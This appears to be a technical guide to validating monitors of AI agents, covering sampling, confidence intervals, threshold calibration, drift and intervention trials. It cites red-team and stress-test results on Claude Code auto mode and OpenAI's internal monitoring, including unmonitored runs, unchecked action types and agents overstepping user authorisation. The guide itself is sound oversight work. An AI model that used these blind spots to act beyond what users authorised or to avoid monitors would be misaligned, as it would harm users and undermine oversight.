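Shadow running means scoring live runs without acting on the scores. These runs involve real customers and real tools, and each one continues to its natural end. Once alarms start stopping runs, nobody can tell whether a stopped run would have succeeded.

The operator should first compare the number of runs in the serving or billing logs with the number the monitor scored. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a review published by METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found that OpenAI's system did not monitor some internal runs at all, so an operator has to validate coverage as well as accuracy. A monitor that scores 80% of runs and detects 60% of the failures in them will detect 48% of all failures, assuming the unscored runs fail equally often. Unscored runs may well fail more often, for example if a crash also stops the logging.

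The shadow period should be long enough to include quiet and busy days, tool outages and whatever else is normal for the deployment. The log should record the time of each would-be alarm and the version of the agent, so the operator can separate runs made before an update from those made after it.

### Labelling a sample

Suppose the monitor scores 10,000 live runs and flags 200. Reviewers check all 200 and find 60 real failures, so precision is 30%. The detection rate is harder to measure because it depends on failures among the 9,800 unflagged runs. Reviewers label 500 of these at random and find 2 failures. At that rate, 0.4%, the unflagged runs contain about 39 failures, and

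detection rate = 60 / (60 + 39) = 60%.

This estimate rests on only two failures. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes any failure rate that would produce so few failures, or so many, less than 2.5% of the time. For 2 in 500, it runs from 0.05% to 1.44%, or between 5 and 141 missed failures. The detection rate could therefore be as high as 60/65 or as low as 60/201. More labels narrow the interval slowly, as the table shows for samples with the same failure rate.

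| Unflagged runs labelled | Failures found | Missed failures (95% interval) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 5–141 | 30–93% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 17–77 | 44–78% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 24–60 | 50–71% |

The intervals in the lower rows are a little too wide because they ignore that fewer runs remain unlabelled.

Labelling errors can easily outnumber the failures. A reviewer who wrongly fails 1% of healthy runs would report about five extra failures in the sample of 500. The judge Dubey measured, which has a 5% false-alarm rate, would report about 25. It is therefore worth having a second person check every failure found among the unflagged runs. Reviewers also need the database records, because a false success looks fine in the transcript. They should not know which runs the monitor flagged.

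The monitor's scores can help decide which runs to label. Suppose 800 of the unflagged runs scored just below the threshold and contain 36 of the 39 missed failures, while the other 9,000 contain 3. If reviewers label n_g of the N_g runs in each group and find x_g failures, the estimated number of missed failures is

Σ N_g · x_g / n_g,

and its variance is Σ N_g² · p_g(1 − p_g) / n_g, where p_g is the group's true failure rate. With 500 labels spread at random over all the unflagged runs, the standard error is about 28 failures. With 250 labels in each group it is about 15, as good as roughly 1,750 random labels.

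That gain depends on the monitor giving its missed failures fairly high scores. Reviewers would usually find no failures among the 250 low-scoring runs, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.2%, or 107 missed failures, so the lower end of the detection estimate would hardly improve. To lower that limit to about 9 missed failures, reviewers would need to label around 3,000 low-scoring runs without finding a failure. An operator can collect that many over several months, provided the deployment doesn't change.

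OpenAI uses a related idea in LASER, which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for safety evaluations. Samples chosen this way are good for finding failures, but the operator can use them to estimate the failure rate only if they know each run's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

### The same monitor on live and synthetic tests

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used monitor with published results for real and synthetic cases. A language model checks shell commands, web requests and other risky actions before they run, and blocks any that the user hasn't authorised. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's messages so the agent can't persuade the model to approve something dangerous. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders them.

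Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 8% to 30%, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The difference may be partly due to the kind of action, since the real cases were not all data leaks. Each real case was an action that an employee refused or someone flagged afterward, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that everyone overlooked. The system may be worse at catching those.

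Most of the misses Anthropic examined would be hard to imitate in a synthetic test. In these cases, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Later tests produced very different miss rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a set of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one planted dangerous command. Ji, Li and colleagues ran an independent stress test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), and BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the results. The stress test used 128 versions of four routine jobs, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a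 service. The versions varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do.

| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from employees' sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in a paid study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements to the classifier | Not given | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues' routine jobs | 142 | 81% |

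The classifier changed between some of these tests, and Claude Opus labelled the actions in the last row, with people checking its labels. A stricter standard for what a user has authorised would raise the miss rate in that row. Even so, an operator could not have predicted the last row from the others. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

Part of the 81% miss rate comes from actions the classifier never checked. Claude Code allows some actions without a check, including edits to files inside the project. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier and the other 64 did. The classifier missed 70% of the actions that reached it.

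Human review is not necessarily a better standard. The paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the planted commands, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were approving prompts while trying to get other work done, which is different from labelling runs, but long labelling queues could cause similar lapses. An operator can measure these lapses by mixing known failures into the queue.

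OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several ways to test the company's internal monitors: recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. Simulated attacks can cover rare events that have not happened yet, and audits can reveal events that nobody thought to simulate.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few live ones

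An operator usually has far more simulated results than labelled live ones. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the simulated results to narrow a live estimate without assuming that the simulator is accurate. It requires some tasks with both a live and a simulated result. The estimate is

ȳ + λ · (f̄_other − f̄_paired),

where ȳ is the average live result on the n paired tasks, f̄_paired is the average simulated result on the same tasks, and f̄_other is the average simulated result on N further tasks. In the original method λ is 1. A later version chooses it from the data. The variance is roughly

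Var(y − λf) / n + λ² · Var(f) / N,

so with a large N almost all the uncertainty comes from the disagreement between live and simulated results.

An operator can estimate how often a monitor's verdict is wrong by combining live and sandbox runs. In a hypothetical example, the monitor is run on 400 tasks in both settings. It is wrong on 48 tasks live (12%) and 36 in the sandbox (9%), including 30 where it is wrong in both. On 10,000 further sandbox tasks, it is wrong 8% of the time, which suggests that the 400 paired tasks were slightly harder than usual. Adjusting the live error rate for this difference gives 12% + (8% − 9%) = 11%, with a margin of ±2.4 percentage points. The live runs alone give a margin of ±3.2 points, and the operator would need about 680 live runs to reach ±2.4 without the sandbox.

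If the monitor had been wrong on mostly different tasks in the two settings, with only four in common, the margin with λ = 1 would have been ±4.3, wider than if the sandbox had been ignored. Choosing λ from the data would have set it close to zero. A simulator also doesn't help if its results never vary. All 240 light trials passed in Zhan and colleagues' smart-home simulator, so its results could not have narrowed an estimate of how often the lights failed.

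The paired tasks must be a random sample of the tasks the operator cares about. If the operator pairs only tasks that are easy to replay, the correction will be right for those tasks but may be wrong for others. Instead of simulated results, the method can also use an LLM judge's verdicts on all the live runs, with human labels on a random sample.

### What driving rules require of a simulator

Regulators of automated vehicles have faced the same question of how far to trust simulated results. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the approval rules for fully automated driving systems, lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulation is credible. The guidelines of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) on testing automated driving take the same approach. Both define credibility by five properties: what the simulation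 can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and conditions under assessment.

A manufacturer has to describe the simulation's purpose and limits, check the software for errors, compare its output with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. Under the UNECE guidelines, simulation is also only one of several kinds of evidence. The others include track tests, tests on public roads, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service.

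The operator of a text agent could apply the same rule to sandbox results. A sandbox might be credible for tool errors, because replayed outages produce the same retries as real ones, but not for customers who give incomplete information. A detection rate from the sandbox would then count as evidence for tool errors only. The operator also has to show that the sandbox is credible for testing monitors, not just agents, since a sandbox that reproduces an agent's success rate may still produce failures that are easier to detect than real ones.

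### Setting the threshold on healthy live runs

With labelled live runs available, the operator can set the threshold by conformal calibration. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, describe a version that suits monitors because it limits false alarms per run instead of per step. It takes N successful runs, finds the highest score that each one reached, and sorts these peak scores. For a maximum false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak score, where

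k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful runs and α = 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the fifth-highest peak.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new healthy run is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new run's peak is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top N + 1 − k places, which has probability (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1), at most α. In the example, this probability is 5 in 100. The guarantee holds however poor the monitor is, so a useless monitor would stay within its false-alarm limit but miss nearly all the failures.

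The smallest false-alarm limit that N healthy runs can support is 1/(N + 1), so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 runs. The limit applies to each monitor separately. Huang and colleagues set one threshold for each of two cameras, so an operator who acts on an alarm from either one could get up to twice as many false alarms.

The 5% in the example is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the operator might have collected. With one set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 1.7% to 10%. Ruan and colleagues found that conformal thresholds could miss their target when the calibration set was small, so their system for stopping doomed runs uses an exact binomial bound. That bound would place the threshold at the second-highest of the 99 peaks instead of the fifth-highest. The operator could then be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was at most 5%,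 but the monitor would detect fewer failures.

The calibration runs must actually be healthy. Suppose an operator wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1% and uses 999 runs that appear successful, but ten are unnoticed failures with the ten highest peak scores. The formula sets the threshold at the tenth-highest peak, which belongs to the lowest-scoring of these failures. The monitor would then raise no false alarms on the calibration runs, but it would miss new failures that score below the threshold. Reviewing the 20 or so highest-scoring calibration runs by hand takes little time and would reveal the problem.

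### How the guarantee fails

If the deployment changes after calibration, new healthy runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. In the following example, healthy peak scores have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, failing runs have a mean of 2, and the threshold allows 5% false alarms. The change shifts healthy and failing scores by the same amount.

| Change in all scores | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
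|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| Up by 1 | 26% | 91% | 0.92 |
| Down by 1 | 0.4% | 26% | 0.92 |

The false-alarm limit still holds in the last row, but the monitor has lost more than half of its detections. Conformal calibration on healthy runs does not guarantee any particular detection rate, even when nothing has changed.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, set detector thresholds on 50 successful simulated robot runs for each group of tasks, then tested them on deliberately altered scenes. When they moved the objects in one group, four of five detectors had a balanced accuracy between 0.495 and 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. Recalibrating would have helped little, because those detectors also ranked the runs poorly, with AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.60. In another group, one of the same detectors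 had an AUROC of 0.815 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.657, which suggests that a better threshold would have helped there. Dubey's thresholds similarly failed on other people's runs, even where the ranking remained good.

If an operator sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of individual step scores, far more than 5% of healthy runs may trigger an alarm, as happened with the judges consulted after every step. Steps in the same run are not independent, so the share of healthy runs that trigger an alarm also depends on how strongly high scores cluster and can't be calculated from the 5% alone.

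*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports this problem in a probe on a robot policy. Within failing runs, the probe distinguished the steps shortly before a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Mahato and Ren set its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with unaltered images. On those same runs, the probe still produced an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run, although warnings were active for only 2.6% of the steps. Some warnings may have been justified, because the policy failed 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images in the main test. The problem arose even though nothing changed between calibration and use. Taking one peak score per run, as in the formula above, avoids it.

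Runs can also depend on each other. If 1,000 calibration runs come from 20 business customers with 50 runs each, runs by the same customer will tend to have similar scores. With a correlation of ρ within groups of m runs, the effective number of independent runs is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 170 independent runs. An operator who expects new customers should calibrate the threshold on some customers and test it on others.

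### How many runs a guarantee needs

After setting the threshold, the operator may want to certify the monitor's recall, meaning to show with 95% confidence that it spares a given share of successful runs. Ruan and colleagues show that a sample can certify recall only up to a limit, however good the monitor is. Suppose the monitor raises no alarm on any of n new successful runs. If its true recall were p, the probability of that result would be pⁿ. The operator can rule out any p for which this probability is below 5%, so the lowest value that remains is

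p = 0.05^(1/n).

If a monitor raises no false alarms on 114 successful runs, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its specificity is 0.974. Certifying a specificity of 0.98 requires n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, or 149 successful runs without a false alarm, and certifying 0.99 requires 299. Each false alarm in the sample raises the number of runs required.

| Recall to certify | No false alarms | One | Two |
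|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 runs | 93 | 124 |
| 0.98 | 149 runs | 236 | 313 |
| 0.99 | 299 runs | 473 | 628 |

The monitor has to be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A monitor with a true recall of exactly 0.99 would get through 299 failed runs without a miss only 5% of the time, while one with a recall of 0.999 would do so 74% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the detection rate, with failing runs in place of successful ones. To certify that a monitor detects at least 90% of failures, an operator has to test it on 29 failures, and it must catch them all. If 1% of runs fail, the operator would need to label about 2,900 randomly sampled runs to find 29 failures. Injected failures are easier to get, but testing on them only certifies that the monitor detects injected failures.

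The runs used to certify a monitor must be separate from those used to choose its thresholds. Ruan and colleagues try thousands of combinations of thresholds, freeze the best one, and then test it on separate runs. If an operator instead tested 20 unacceptable thresholds on the same sample, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there could be a 64% chance that at least one would pass. A certificate also assumes that later runs resemble the sample, so it no longer holds when the deployment changes.

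### Trying out the intervention

An operator who acts on accurate alarms can still do harm, as Vasudev and colleagues found with their critic. To find the cause, they replaced the critic with simpler rules on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The figures are for Qwen-3-8B, with interruptions that undo the last action.

| When the system interrupts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57% |
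| When the critic predicts failure, best threshold | 54% |
| Only after step 5 | 53% |
| When the critic predicts failure, usual threshold | 51% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49% |
| At half of all steps, at random | 42% |

The critic did little better than random interruptions, so most of the harm came from interrupting at all. Nearly all of the harm happened in the agent's first two steps, when an interruption often made the agent abandon an answer that was already correct. More informative warnings did not reliably help. They raised Qwen's success rate from 50% to 54%, still below the 57% without interruptions, and lowered another model's from 37% to 25%.

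Better prediction would not have helped much either. Interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail would have added 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11. Both ranges are upper limits that assume perfect judgement, but they suggest that an operator with spare computation should consider running tasks twice before considering interruption.

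Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention, to estimate how many failing runs it rescues and how many successful ones it ruins. A pilot this small gives only rough estimates. Their ALFWorld percentages are consistent with 9 ruined runs out of the 16 that succeeded without the intervention. With so few runs, the true share ruined could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, which puts the break-even failure rate between 71% and 87%. The agent failed 89% of the time, just above that range, so the conclusion that the intervention helps still holds. If an agent failed only 1% of the time, a pilot of 50 tasks would have a 61% chance of containing no failures, in which case it couldn't show whether the intervention rescues any runs.

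Comparing an attempt with the intervention to one without it also confuses the intervention's effect with chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, about half of its successes will become failures on a second attempt, even without any interruption. Running the agent twice without the monitor shows how much of the apparent harm is due to chance.

Because the operator can't repeat a customer's request in deployment, the trial randomises whether the system acts on alarms. When the monitor raises its first alarm in a run, the system acts on it with a probability of one half and otherwise only records it. That choice holds for the rest of the run. Reviewers then decide whether the run succeeded, without knowing which group it was in. In the labelling example, 70% of the flagged runs would have succeeded without help. Detecting an improvement to 80%, with the usual 80% statistical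 power, would take about 290 flagged runs in each group. If the operator instead switched the whole monitor on for a random half of all traffic, the same improvement would raise the overall success rate only from about 99.0% to 99.2%, and the trial would need around 35,000 runs in each group.

Randomisation matters because users who choose a monitored mode may differ from those who don't. Among live sessions flagged by its safety pipeline, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. Anthropic does not describe any random assignment, so the two modes may have been used for different kinds of work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and the share of sessions that get flagged may differ between the modes.

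Ignoring half of the alarms would be irresponsible when the actions are dangerous, so the comparison group can use the existing safeguard instead, such as asking a person. The operator can also choose an intervention that does little damage when the alarm is false. For example, when Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Limiting the damage is important because even with a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent.

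After the trial, the operator should keep leaving a small random share of harmless alarms unanswered. Those runs show what happens without a response and supply new data for setting the threshold.

### Watching for drift

The number of alarms is the easiest thing to watch. If a monitor flags 2% of 10,000 weekly runs, the count has a standard deviation of about 14 from chance alone, so a count outside the range from 158 to 242 is unlikely to be chance. If runs come in clusters, the count normally varies more, and the operator should base the range on several ordinary weeks. A count below the range deserves as much attention as one above it, because in Shire and Kim's tests, one model update halved a probe's detection rate and also reduced its false alarms.

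Even a large loss of detection may not show up in alarm counts. In the labelling example, 60 of the 200 weekly alarms are real, so if the detection rate fell by half, the count would drop to 170, well within the normal range. Operators can detect such a loss only by labelling runs, which takes time. Suppose reviewers label 500 unflagged runs a week and usually find 2 failures. Finding 7 or more would be a clear warning, but if missed failures doubled, reviewers would find that many in only about one week in nine. The operator should therefore also test the total number of failures found over several months.

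The operator should write down in advance what will trigger a response. The limits below fit the example and would differ elsewhere.

| What the operator watches | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's model, instructions or tools | Any change | Return to shadow running and collect new healthy runs |
| Share of runs scored | Below 99% | Repair the logging before interpreting other figures |
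| Weekly alarms | Below 158 or above 242 | Label extra flagged and unflagged runs |
| False alarms among labelled healthy runs | Above the certified limit | Reset the threshold |
| Failures among 500 unflagged runs | 7 or more | Check whether failing runs still score higher; retrain the monitor if not |

Resetting the threshold every week on the most recent runs, instead of waiting for a trigger, can hide a slow decline in the agent's performance. If the agent gradually starts to skip a step and reviewers don't notice, the faulty runs enter the healthy set and raise the threshold. An operator who keeps the original calibration runs can compare each new threshold with the first one and investigate if the threshold keeps moving in the same direction.
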